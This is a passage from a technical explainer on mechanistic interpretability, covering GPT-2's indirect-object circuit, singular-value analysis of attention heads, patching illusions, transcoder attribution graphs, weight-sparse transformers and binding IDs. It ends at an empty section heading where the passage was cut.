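Wang and colleagues then asked what information the four heads send. The name movers could avoid the first "John" because of its position, the name itself, or both. To separate the two, they patched in the inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences. Replacing all names with random ones in the same pattern preserves the position information but makes the name information irrelevant. Swapping the two names in the first clause inverts the position information and keeps the name information. The table shows the average logit difference for each combination.

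| Name information | Original position | Inverted position |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The results are close to a simple sum,

$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{name}},$$

where each $S$ is 1 for the original information and −1 for inverted information, and $S_{\text{name}}$ is 0 for random names. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. With both inverted, the model prefers "John" almost as strongly as it normally prefers "Mary".

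The position information comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Altering it in their outputs causes at least 88% of the drop caused by altering it in the inhibition heads. Changing the name in those outputs, but not its position, causes less than 8% of that drop. This is good evidence that the signal is used, because it identifies which heads write it, which heads read it and what it contains, though not its direction in the residual stream.

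### Finding the signal in the weights

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) looked for these directions in the weights. They first tried the composition score for whole heads, but it was so noisy that pairs known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

The remedy was singular value decomposition, which splits a head's OV circuit into simple parts:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_{k} s_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

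A head in GPT-2 small has 64 parts, each of which reads along one direction $v_k$ and writes along one direction $u_k$, with strength $s_k$. The squared composition score of the whole head is the average of the parts' squared scores, weighted by $s_k^2$. Suppose that all 64 parts are equally strong, and that one has a squared score of 0.3 while the others have 0.01 each. The average is then about 0.015, the same as if every part had a squared score of 0.015, so the one strong connection can't be detected from the whole head's score.

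When Merullo and colleagues scored the parts separately, the connections stood out. One part of inhibition head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above the average for composition with the queries of name mover 9.9. Each of the other inhibition heads also had one dominant part. Two parts of duplicate-token head 3.0 connected strongly to the inhibition heads through value composition. On sequences of random tokens, the directions of these two parts separated repeated tokens from new ones quite well, so information about repetition can be decoded there too.

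The method found no such outlier for key composition in the link from previous-token head 4.11 to induction head 5.5. This does not contradict the communication map, where a previous-token head in layer 4 had the strongest key composition with the induction heads. An induction head has to match any token in the vocabulary, which probably takes many directions at once, whereas the inhibition heads only need to indicate one of two positions.

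To test whether the signal is used, Merullo and colleagues deleted one part at a time by setting its $s_k$ to zero. They then measured the inhibition score, which is name mover 9.9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first occurrence of the repeated name. Deleting the part with the highest composition score generally lowered the inhibition score by 7–14%, though the effect was weak for head 7.3. These drops are modest, but each deletion affected only one direction in one of four heads that do similar work. In another test, they kept only the part of each inhibition head with the highest composition score, and the inhibition score fell from about 0.7 to 0.3. When they kept only the part with the largest $s_k$, it fell to 0.04, so the heads do not send this signal along their strongest writing direction.

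Merullo and colleagues also replaced the whole output of head 8.10 with a multiple of a single vector $u_k$, so nothing the head attended to could affect that output. Multiples of one sign made the name mover avoid the first name in the sentence, and multiples of the other sign made it avoid the second, whichever name was repeated. The sign therefore indicates a position, regardless of which name is there. Random heads and other parts of the inhibition heads did not have this effect.

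The intervention is needed because the weights can contain a strong channel that the name task barely uses. Among all heads before layer 9, head 8.3 contains the part that composes most strongly with name mover 9.9, yet deleting this part changes the inhibition score by less than 0.01. Head 8.3 seems to serve another purpose. In sentences such as "I saw the book. I am reading the", it gives about 35% of its attention to an object that suits the verb, against about 5% to one that does not. Adding a multiple of its writing direction raised name mover 9.9's attention to the same words only from 9% to 12%, and not in every text.

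### The Laundry List task

On ordinary web text, the inhibition heads are most active in lists, where the model should avoid repeating an item. Merullo and colleagues therefore built a task with more than two candidates. Each prompt lists objects to buy, then starts naming them in the order they will be bought, stopping before the last one. For example, the model should complete "Today, I need a pencil, a cup and an apple. First I'll buy the cup, then the pencil, then the" with "apple". They made 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20.

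GPT-2 small becomes less accurate as the list grows, and it tends to name the last object on the original list whether or not it is correct. The architecture alone does not explain this, because attention can reach any position equally easily. Merullo and colleagues suspected that the positions were competing for room in the small subspace the inhibition heads write to.

With more than two objects, scaling a single vector was no longer enough, because it made the name mover attend only to the first or last object. The next experiment combined the main directions of three inhibition heads and tried every point on a grid in the resulting three-dimensional space. Different regions of the space directed the name mover to different objects, and each additional object took up a wedge between the others. At about nine or ten objects, the wedges became thin and started to break up.

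The experimenters also tried to improve the model's answers by setting the three components to a point in the region for the correct object. Accuracy often rose by over 20%. With three objects it went from 64% to 86%, and with eight it reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. The experimenters chose the region by looking up the right answer, so the model did not get better at working out which object is missing. The experiment shows that better use of the channel improves accuracy, but it also suggests that the channel's capacity is limited, because accuracy falls as the list grows even when the experimenters supply the correct region.

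Larger models have the same difficulty but get worse more slowly as the number of objects grows. Pythia-6.9B does well with up to about ten objects. Merullo and colleagues did not establish whether it uses the same mechanism with more capacity or a different one.

### Patching a dormant path

Interventions on a subspace have a weakness of their own. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a patch can change the answer through a path that the network does not normally use. Let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be a component's activity on texts A and B. Patching from A into B along a unit vector $v$ gives

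$$h_B' = h_B + (v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B)\,v.$$

Copying the activity along $v$ from one text to another can change the answer only if that activity differs between the texts and a change along $v$ can affect the output. But $v$ can meet these conditions by combining two unrelated directions, where the activity along one differs between the texts and a change along the other affects the output.

Suppose the first coordinate distinguishes the texts but nothing reads it. A later component reads the second coordinate, but it is zero on both texts. Let $h_A = (4, 0)$ and $h_B = (-4, 0)$, and patch along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The result is

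$$h_B' = (-4, 0) + (4, 4) = (0, 4).$$

The later component now receives 4, a value that neither text produces on its own. The patch created this signal by activating a dormant direction, but the output changes as if the patch had transferred the signal from A to B. Replacing the whole vector with $h_A$ would not have changed the output, because the later component would still have received zero.

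This can easily happen in MLP layers because many dimensions of their activation space have no effect on the stream. In GPT-2 small, each layer has at least 2,304 such dimensions, since its 3,072 neuron activations determine only 768 output numbers. Makelov and colleagues found the illusion in the name task. They used gradient descent to search an MLP layer for a direction that would change the answer when patched, and found one that seemed to encode the position of the names, although the layer contributes almost nothing to the circuit.

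Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely that the layer contains two genuine signals that cancel each other until the patch disturbs the balance. By their analysis, nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components should contain such a direction, so the model would need cancelling pairs of signals in almost all of these layers. They think the same effect explains why researchers can edit a fact into weights that do not seem to store it.

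They still see a use for subspace patching. They applied the same search elsewhere in the name circuit, found a direction for position, and confirmed its role with further tests of the mechanism. They also argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion than the inside of an MLP layer. One likely reason is that nearly every direction in the stream affects at least one later component.

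Merullo and colleagues tested their own directions against this objection by patching the inhibition subspaces between sentences with minimal differences. The average logit difference fell by 97.5%, almost to zero, and the model switched to the other name in 35% of cases. On the same two measures, a baseline from Makelov and colleagues scored −8% and 0%, while a vector optimised directly for the task scored 111.5% and 45.1%.

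These numbers show that the subspaces can control the answer, but a dormant path could produce similar numbers. Two facts together make that explanation unlikely. Merullo and colleagues took the directions from the weights of heads that path patching had already connected, rather than searching for directions that would change the output. Deleting the corresponding parts also weakened the name mover's normal behaviour.

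### Heads that take over after an ablation

An ablation can also miss a signal that the model does use. Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers by replacing their outputs with averages over sentences containing three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%, which on its own would suggest that the name movers hardly matter.

Other heads had taken over, and Wang and colleagues identified eight of them as backup name movers. Four of these resemble the ordinary name movers, while the rest have more varied attention patterns. Head 10.7, which normally lowers the score of the correct name, began to raise it. Wang and colleagues suggest that dropout may be responsible, though they did not test this. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training, which favours models that can cope with missing parts. The problem also occurs outside this circuit. Makelov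 and colleagues cite 2023 work by McGrath and colleagues showing that dormant backup behaviour can hide a component's importance in large language models.

When path patching measures a head's direct effect on the output, it avoids this problem by holding all the other heads at their original outputs, so the backups cannot compensate. Wang and colleagues found the name movers this way.

Backup heads also make it harder to show that a circuit is complete. With every other head ablated, the 26 heads of the name circuit still produce 87% of the full model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues therefore used a harder test, removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and comparing the results. The results stayed close when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.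 The full model must therefore have ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

Similarly, *Causal Head Gating* (Nam et al., 2025) found more generally that language models contain several small sets of heads that are each sufficient for a task, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active.

### Circuits for single prompts

The experiments so far average over many sentences, and patching also needs a second text for comparison. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, instead start from one attention decision on one text. They decompose the QK circuit of the attending head, so the score between positions $i$ and $j$ becomes

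$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j = \sum_k (x_i^\top u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^\top x_j).$$

Here $u_k$, $v_k$ and $\sigma_k$ come from the singular value decomposition of $W_{QK}$. Usually 20 or fewer of the 64 terms account for the whole score, and often only two or three do. The rest roughly cancel. Inhibition head 8.6 uses about the same six terms across the name sentences. Duplicate-token head 3.0 uses a broad range of terms, as expected of a head that compares whole tokens.

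Franco and Crovella then looked at which earlier heads had written along the important directions, and repeated the process from those heads to trace the connections further back. To check the connections, they removed or doubled the relevant part of an earlier head's output. With some exceptions, removing it made the model worse at the name task and doubling it made the model better. When they altered only what one later head received, tiny changes in the right directions were enough to affect performance. The cosine similarity between that head's input before and after the change was generally above 0.999.

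Franco and Crovella (2025) then proposed a stricter definition in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*. They look for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended where it did if those components had not written to that subspace. They call this attention-causal communication (ACC).

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, February 2026) introduced an improved version, ACC++, which treats each combination of an earlier component and a singular direction as a separate candidate signal. It estimates how much each candidate adds to the attention weight, then removes candidates in order of that estimate until the weight falls below a threshold. For example, if a head gives "Mary" a weight of 0.8 and removing two candidates brings it below the threshold,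 those two are the signals. The method recalculates the softmax after each removal because a write that raises the scores of all positions equally does not change where the head attends.

ACC++ produces much smaller circuits than ACC. For the name task, the average circuit in GPT-2 small shrank from 205 components and 639 connections to 85 components and 154 connections. In Gemma-2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, it shrank from 688 components and 7,086 connections to 87 and 215. Most of the signals lie along a single direction.

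The single-prompt circuits also show that GPT-2 small completes these sentences in more than one way. They fall into two clear groups, depending on whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening clause. Name mover 9.9 appears in both groups but receives very different signals. In sentences like the running example, where the correct name comes second, four heads mark it with a feature that Franco and colleagues label "second item in a parallel pair". When the correct name comes first, this feature cannot identify it, and 9.9 responds to more general signs of parallel structure. In Pythia-160M, the circuits vary more with the wording of the sentence than with the order of the names.

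In mGPT, a multilingual model, the English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the task also use many of the same components but partly different signals. Circuits differ more between more distantly related languages, with a correlation of 0.88, but this is based on only six language pairs. A diagram of only which heads take part would not show these differences.

The descriptions of the signals are less certain than the connections. A language model proposes each description from texts in which the signal is strong, and a second step tests whether the description fits those texts better than it fits random texts. By this test, 63% of the signals are interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

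ACC++ also tests something narrower than path patching does. It establishes that a signal caused a head to attend somewhere, which is a form of use but need not affect the final answer. Franco and colleagues therefore ran separate ablations on the name task and found that the signals often affected performance. The method does not explain what caused an MLP layer to write a signal. Because it explains only attention weights, it also does not cover what a head copies through its values, including a central link in the name circuit, the V-composition between the duplicate-token and inhibition heads.

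### The same task in a tiny model

A symbolic version of indirect object identification can be solved without GPT-2's long chain of heads. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained small models on a version with six names and two marker tokens. The models had no MLP layers or normalisation, and their streams had eight dimensions. A model with one head learned to predict one of the two names in the prompt, but not to pick the correct one. A model with a single layer of two heads solved the task perfectly.

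Because the two heads are in the same layer, their writes are combined only when the unembedding reads the stream. Let $c$ be the direction of the correct name and $w$ that of the wrong one. The first head writes roughly $c + w$, and the second writes roughly $c - w$. The sum is

$$(c + w) + (c - w) = 2c,$$

so the wrong name cancels out. The real outputs are less tidy, because the second head's write also has a component along $c + w$.

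Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each, where the second head can read the first head's output. To find out how the second head used this output, Adhikari subtracted it from that head's queries, values or keys in turn. Accuracy fell by about 100% when it was removed from the queries, 93% from the values and 27% from the keys. This model did come to depend on communication between heads, mainly through Q- and V-composition, which also link the later stages of GPT-2's circuit.

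These models handled only 60 possible sequences, and every training batch contained all of them, so their perfect scores don't show whether they could handle new names or longer sentences. Adhikari suggests that GPT-2's circuit is more complicated because its heads must also serve many other tasks. The experiment does not test this, but it shows that a model can solve the basic version of the task without passing any result from one head to another.

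## Tracing signals between learned features

The inhibition heads of GPT-2 small help to complete sentences about John and Mary and also help with shopping lists, so we can't tell what such a head has signalled just from knowing that it is active. Neurons are often even less informative, because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons but needs to represent three features: French text, Python code and chess. It could use the activation patterns $(1, 0)$ for French, $(0, 1)$ for Python and $(0.7, 0.7)$ for chess. The first neuron then responds to both French and chess, and the second to both Python and chess. Ablating the first neuron to remove French would also damage the chess feature. As long as only one feature is present at a time, the pair of activations still identifies it, but a researcher who studies one neuron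 at a time would be misled.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The usual remedy is to train a second, much wider network whose units, also called features, each respond to one thing. Each unit reads along an encoder direction and writes along a decoder direction. In the example, the encoder direction $(1, -1)$ picks out French, because it gives 1 for French, −1 for Python and 0 for chess. The decoder direction for French is $(1, 0)$.

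Three kinds of network differ in what they reconstruct:

| Network | What its features read | What it reconstructs |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | an activation vector, such as the stream at one layer | the same vector |
| Transcoder | the input of one MLP layer | the output of that MLP layer |
| Cross-layer transcoder | the stream at the feature's own layer | the outputs of all MLP layers, with each feature contributing to its own layer and every later one |

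Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features, so that only a few are active on any token. A sparse autoencoder can show what the residual stream contains before and after an MLP layer, but it does not simplify the non-linear computation in between. A transcoder replaces that computation with its own features.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders. Leaving out biases, the features at layer $\ell$ and the reconstructed MLP output are

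$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The largest version for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and a reconstruction error of about 21.7%.

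Cross-layer transcoder features write to many layers, which shortens the chains a researcher has to follow. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a path of seven features that all represented Copenhagen, each activating the next. The cross-layer version merged them into features at layer 1. However, the ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer version did not show. If the original model relies on this reinforcement, the cross-layer transcoder misrepresents the mechanism even where it reproduces the correct output.

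### Virtual weights and interference

Suppose an earlier feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and decoder direction $d_s$. It adds $a_s d_s$ to the stream. A later feature $t$ with encoder direction $e_t$ receives

$$e_t^\top (a_s d_s) = a_s\,(e_t^\top d_s).$$

The factor $V_{st} = e_t^\top d_s$ is the virtual weight from $s$ to $t$. For a cross-layer transcoder, $d_s$ is the sum of everything $s$ writes from its own layer up to the layer just before $t$. The virtual weight is the same dot product that determines whether one neuron reads another, with learned features in place of neurons.

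A large virtual weight between two features does not always mean that one passes useful information to the other. Suppose a feature $t$ promotes names of games and has encoder direction $(1, 0)$ and a threshold of 0.7. A feature for board games writes along $(1, 0)$, so its virtual weight to $t$ is 1. The same two-dimensional stream also has to hold a feature for tax law, which writes along $(0.6, 0.8)$, so its virtual weight to $t$ is 0.6, although tax law has nothing to do with games. On a text about tax law, $t$ receives 0.6, which is below its threshold, so it does not activate. The 0.6 is an interference weight, a by-product of superposition. It would affect $t$'s activation only in a text about both subjects, where $t$ would receive 1.6 instead of 1.

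With millions of features, nearly every pair has some virtual weight. Ameisen and colleagues looked at a real feature for naming games in the 18-layer model and found that many of its strongest connections led to unrelated features. They therefore weighted each connection by how often the two features are active together:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}$$

Suppose that in a sample of 100 tokens, the board-game feature and $t$ are both active at strength 1 on the same ten tokens, and the tax-law feature is active on ten others. The board-game connection stays at 1, and the tax-law connection drops to 0. In the real model, this filter removed many unrelated connections and kept sensible ones, such as the link with a feature for ultimate frisbee.

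A serious flaw of the filter is that it misses strong suppression. If one feature reliably suppresses another, the two are never active together, so the filter gives their connection a value of zero. It can also exaggerate tiny virtual weights between features that often occur together. The amount of interference is also uncertain. In a sample of about 150 million tokens, a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights joined features that were never active together, but the sample may have missed rare texts in which they are.

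### An attribution graph, step by step

An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others on a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues built one for the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which an 18-layer model completes with "DAG".

The cross-layer transcoder's features replace the model's MLP neurons. On a set of prompts that the original 18-layer model gets right without being very confident, its largest replacement matched its most likely next token only half the time. For each prompt, the experimenters therefore add the remaining error at every layer and position as a constant.

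The method also fixes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The resulting model reproduces the original's activations and output exactly on this prompt, and its only remaining non-linear steps are the features' thresholds.

The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ measures how much $s$ contributes to $t$'s input. It equals $a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ sums the weights of every linear path between the two features. The direct path contributes the virtual weight. Other paths pass through the OV circuits of attention heads, which allow a feature at the token "Digital" to affect features at the end of the prompt. Suppose the "Digital" feature has activation 4, a head at the last position gives that token an attention weight of 0.5, and the head's OV circuit turns the feature's decoder direction into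 a vector whose dot product with $e_t$ is 0.6. If this is the only path, the edge is $4 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 1.2$. If all edges into $t$ sum to 2, the "Digital" feature supplies 60% of $t$'s input.

**Prune.** Even a short prompt can have millions of edges. To find the important ones, the experimenters take absolute values and divide each feature's incoming edges by their sum, which gives a matrix $A$ of shares. The influence along a path is the product of its shares. If "Digital" supplies 60% of the input to $t$, and $t$ supplies half the input to the output, this path counts for 0.3. The total over paths of every length is

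$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

The researchers keep only the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then only the most important edges between them. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. They then group similar features by hand. For instance, three features respond to "digital" in different contexts and spellings, but here all three matter only because the word starts with D.

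The finished graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their initials, and from those features to "DAG". To test the graph, the experimenters reversed the sign of the activations of a group of features in the original model. Reversing either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" features weakened the features for saying "DA", as expected from the graph.

These tests are weaker than they look because, with attention frozen, a direct edge consists of fixed linear steps and is almost bound to pass. A stronger test is whether the effect continues through the next feature to the output. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first. But when Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the original model and the replacement model in the same way, the responses matched well after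 one layer and much less well after several. They also often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values to change the answer. The graphs are therefore better evidence for the main route of a signal than for its exact size.

Researchers at five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have since replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools.

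### Errors and unexplained attention

The constants that make the replacement exact appear in the graph as error nodes. These have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so signals cannot be traced back past them. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the experimenters could not trace the source of the refusal. The graphs also leave out inactive features, although suppressing a feature can decide an answer.

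Freezing attention leaves even more unexplained. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that this output came from the earlier "Sally", but not why any head attended there, which is the main thing an account of an induction circuit needs to explain.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of this gap. They wrote the stream at both positions as a sum of SAE features, so that the attention score becomes a sum over pairs of features,

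$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j \approx \sum_{s,t} a_s(i)\, a_t(j)\; d_s^\top W_{QK}\, d_t,$$

plus terms for biases and errors. They also calculated how much each head contributes to each edge, so that they knew which heads to examine.

For the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads attend to names, especially names of aunts and uncles. Earlier heads had marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt. When the experimenters removed this mark from the keys of the relevant heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. With "Aunt Mary Sue", a second "Mary" also matches a feature for "the token after Mary". This is close to the textbook induction mechanism, so Haiku combines exact matching with matching by category.

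Attention heads can also compare concepts directly. When Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" if the two match, and another set does so if they don't. Replacing a yellow feature with a red one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The experimenters found no clear sign that the model first computed the banana's colour and then compared it with the one in the question.

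The number of possible routes through several layers of heads grows exponentially, so Kamath and colleagues used SAEs at every layer to break the routes into single steps. This means that edges through MLP layers are no longer linear. Their method also explains attention scores one position at a time, and researchers still have to look by hand for scores at other positions that influenced the outcome. ACC++, the method of Franco and colleagues, accounts for this competition between positions and needs no replacement model.

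### Models trained with sparse weights

One can also train a model to be less tangled from the start, rather than untangling it afterwards. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

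Sparse weights give the individual coordinates of the residual stream a meaning that they lack in an ordinary transformer. Rotating the stream would mix the coordinates and fill in the zeros in the weights, so the model would no longer be sparse. Each neuron reads and writes only a few coordinates, which Gao and colleagues call residual channels, so a result can be followed through these channels from one neuron to the next.

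Their clearest example closes a string in Python, which must end with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes (neurons, attention channels, and reads or writes of single coordinates) and nine connections. It works in two steps:

1. At the opening mark, two neurons in the first MLP layer write to the stream. One is positive for either kind of mark and so detects a quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
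2. At the end of the string, a head in layer 10 has a constant positive query. It uses the detector as its key, so it attends to the opening mark, and it uses the other neuron's output as its value.

Suppose the detector writes 1 at the opening mark and 0 elsewhere, and the second neuron writes 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one. If the head gives the opening mark a weight of 0.9, it writes 0.9 or −0.9 at the end of the string. A positive value raises the score of a double mark, and a negative value raises the score of a single one. The detector's output therefore determines where the head looks (K-composition), and the second neuron's output determines what it copies (V-composition).

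The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which this circuit uses nine. Gao and colleagues therefore hope that one could find such a circuit without knowing the task in advance. They are less hopeful about a circuit that counts nested brackets, whose six main channels have 283 connections. That circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all previous tokens and treats a large average as deep nesting. If this is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Long lists did cause this error, both in this model and in ordinary models of similar ability. Because the mechanism correctly predicted behaviour on new inputs, the evidence for it is stronger than if it had only fit the inputs that suggested it.

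Over 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same training loss. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be interpreted one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models.

But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect the approach to scale to the most capable models. To partly get around this, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model and used the maps to carry the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other quotation mark. The effect was smaller in a second test, on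 whether a line of code should end in a colon.

### Decomposing the weights themselves

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, keep the ordinary model and split its weight matrices instead. Each matrix becomes a sum of simple pieces,

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top,$$

where each piece reads along one direction $v_c$ and writes along one direction $u_c$. Singular value decomposition has the same form, but here there can be more pieces than dimensions, and training chooses them by their effect on the model's output.

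Training favours sets of pieces in which only a few are necessary on any one token. A second network predicts which ones are necessary, and removing any combination of the others should not change the output. If two pieces cancel each other out, both therefore count as necessary, because removing only one changes the output even though removing both does not. During training, the method also searches for the most damaging combinations it is allowed to remove.

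Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They obtained about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average token needs 205. Using only the necessary pieces raised the loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the threshold for counting a piece as necessary. The original model had reached that loss after about a tenth of its training, so the decomposition still misses a good deal. A longer search for damaging combinations also breaks it, though Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance would not necessarily be desirable.

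The method has one clear advantage over transcoders, whose features tend to split into narrower ones as the dictionary grows. For example, Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", but no single feature was active on all of them. By contrast, when Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000.

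The pieces also span attention heads. In the model's second layer, one query piece and one key piece, both needed on nearly every token, together direct attention to recent tokens. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had shown it. A "previous-token head" may therefore be only the most visible part of a mechanism that several heads share.

Bushnaq and colleagues examined whether heads that share the decision about where to look also fetch the same information. They compared the subspaces that the heads' OV circuits read and write, giving more weight to directions in which the data vary. The read subspaces overlapped about as much as random ones or slightly less, and the write subspaces overlapped about as much as random ones or slightly more. This weakly suggests that the heads fetch different information from the same token, which would let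 the layer move more information than one head could. However, the differences from chance are very small, and the comparison does not test whether later components use what the heads write.

### How consistent and specific are circuits?

If a circuit explains how a model does a task, most of its parts should recur from one example to the next, and removing them should harm that task more than others. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured both properties for six tasks, including addition and the name task, in five models with two to four billion parameters. They ranked the parts of each model with two methods that use gradients or similar signals to estimate the effect of patching. They took the top 10% as the circuit for each example, and the parts that appeared in at least half of 1,000 such circuits as the circuit for the task.

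When the parts were attention heads and whole MLP layers, the task circuit covered a median of 89% of each example's circuit by one method and 78% by the other. But these circuits were hardly specific to their tasks, since ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than ablating another task's. When the parts were single MLP neurons, ablating a task's own neurons did far more damage than ablating another task's, but the shared neurons covered only about 4% of each example's circuit.

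For the same task, the two methods found circuits of attention heads and MLP layers with an overlap of 0.23, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The circuits that the first method found for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. A circuit diagram may therefore depend more on the method than on the task.

Li and Subramani report preliminary evidence that circuits made of learned features also fail to be both consistent and specific. The low specificity of the larger circuits comes mostly from MLP layers that all the tasks use. The tasks may still use different signals, since two tasks can depend on the same MLP layer but use different directions of its output.

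## Signals that point to other positions

In the name task, the inhibition heads mainly signal a position, and the name comes from elsewhere in the sentence. Such a signal is a pointer, which identifies where some content is without carrying it. The mark at that position that matches the pointer is the address, and the content a head fetches from there is the payload.

A single attention head can do the fetching. The pointer $p_i$ is part of the stream at position $i$, where the model needs the content. The address $a_j$ and the payload $c_j$ are both part of the stream at an earlier position $j$. Ignoring everything else in these vectors, the head computes

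$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{p_i^\top W_{QK}\, a_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad \Delta(i) = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, c_j,$$

where $d_h$ is the number of dimensions in the head's queries. The pointer enters the query, the address enters the key and the payload enters the value. Pointer and address can be different vectors, as long as $W_{QK}$ gives matching pairs a high score.

Suppose the word "beer" has address 1, "coffee" has address 2, and the final position holds a pointer to 2. If a match scores 4 and a mismatch scores 0, the softmax gives "coffee" a weight of 0.98 and "beer" 0.02, so the head writes almost entirely "coffee". Changing only the pointer, to 1, would make it write almost entirely "beer". The induction circuit works similarly. The trace of "Barack" is the address, "Obama" is the payload, and the repeated "Barack" serves as its own pointer.

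Patching can distinguish a pointer from a signal that carries the content. Researchers can patch the signal from the text above into a text whose second drink is tea. If the answer becomes "coffee", the signal carried the word, and if it becomes "tea", the signal was a pointer.

### Binding identifiers

A text may state that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To answer where Bob lives, a model needs more than features for two people and two countries, because it also has to keep Bob with Thailand. Psychologists call this the binding problem. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that language models solve it by giving both members of a pair the same abstract mark, a binding ID. In their additive hypothesis, the model represents a name $e$ and a country $a$ in pair $k$ as

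$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k).$$

The $f$ terms depend only on the word, and the $b$ terms only on the pair.

If this is right, one can change a binding without changing any word. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the vectors of the second country over many texts and subtracted the average for the first country. The countries cancel out, leaving $b_A(1) - b_A(0)$. Adding this difference to "France" and subtracting it from "Thailand" should swap their IDs, so that the model places Bob in Paris. The table shows how often LLaMA-30B still answered according to the original text, after a correction for its general preference for some answers.

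| IDs exchanged | Asked about the first person | Asked about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| Names | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping both sets of IDs restored the original answers, as expected if only the match between them matters. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The IDs are also not simply token positions. When Feng and Steinhardt altered the rotary embeddings so that the two names appeared to have swapped places, the answers hardly changed.

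Binding IDs carry over between tasks to some extent. In lists of three people and countries, IDs taken from sentences about fruit gave 80% accuracy and IDs from sentences about coloured shapes gave 71%, compared with 88% for the task's own IDs and 33% for chance. But models do not always use them. In a multiple-choice task that assigned letters to "Positive" and "Negative", Tulu-13B appeared to store the letter itself with the option instead of linking the two through a shared ID.

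### Bob, Carla and two drinks

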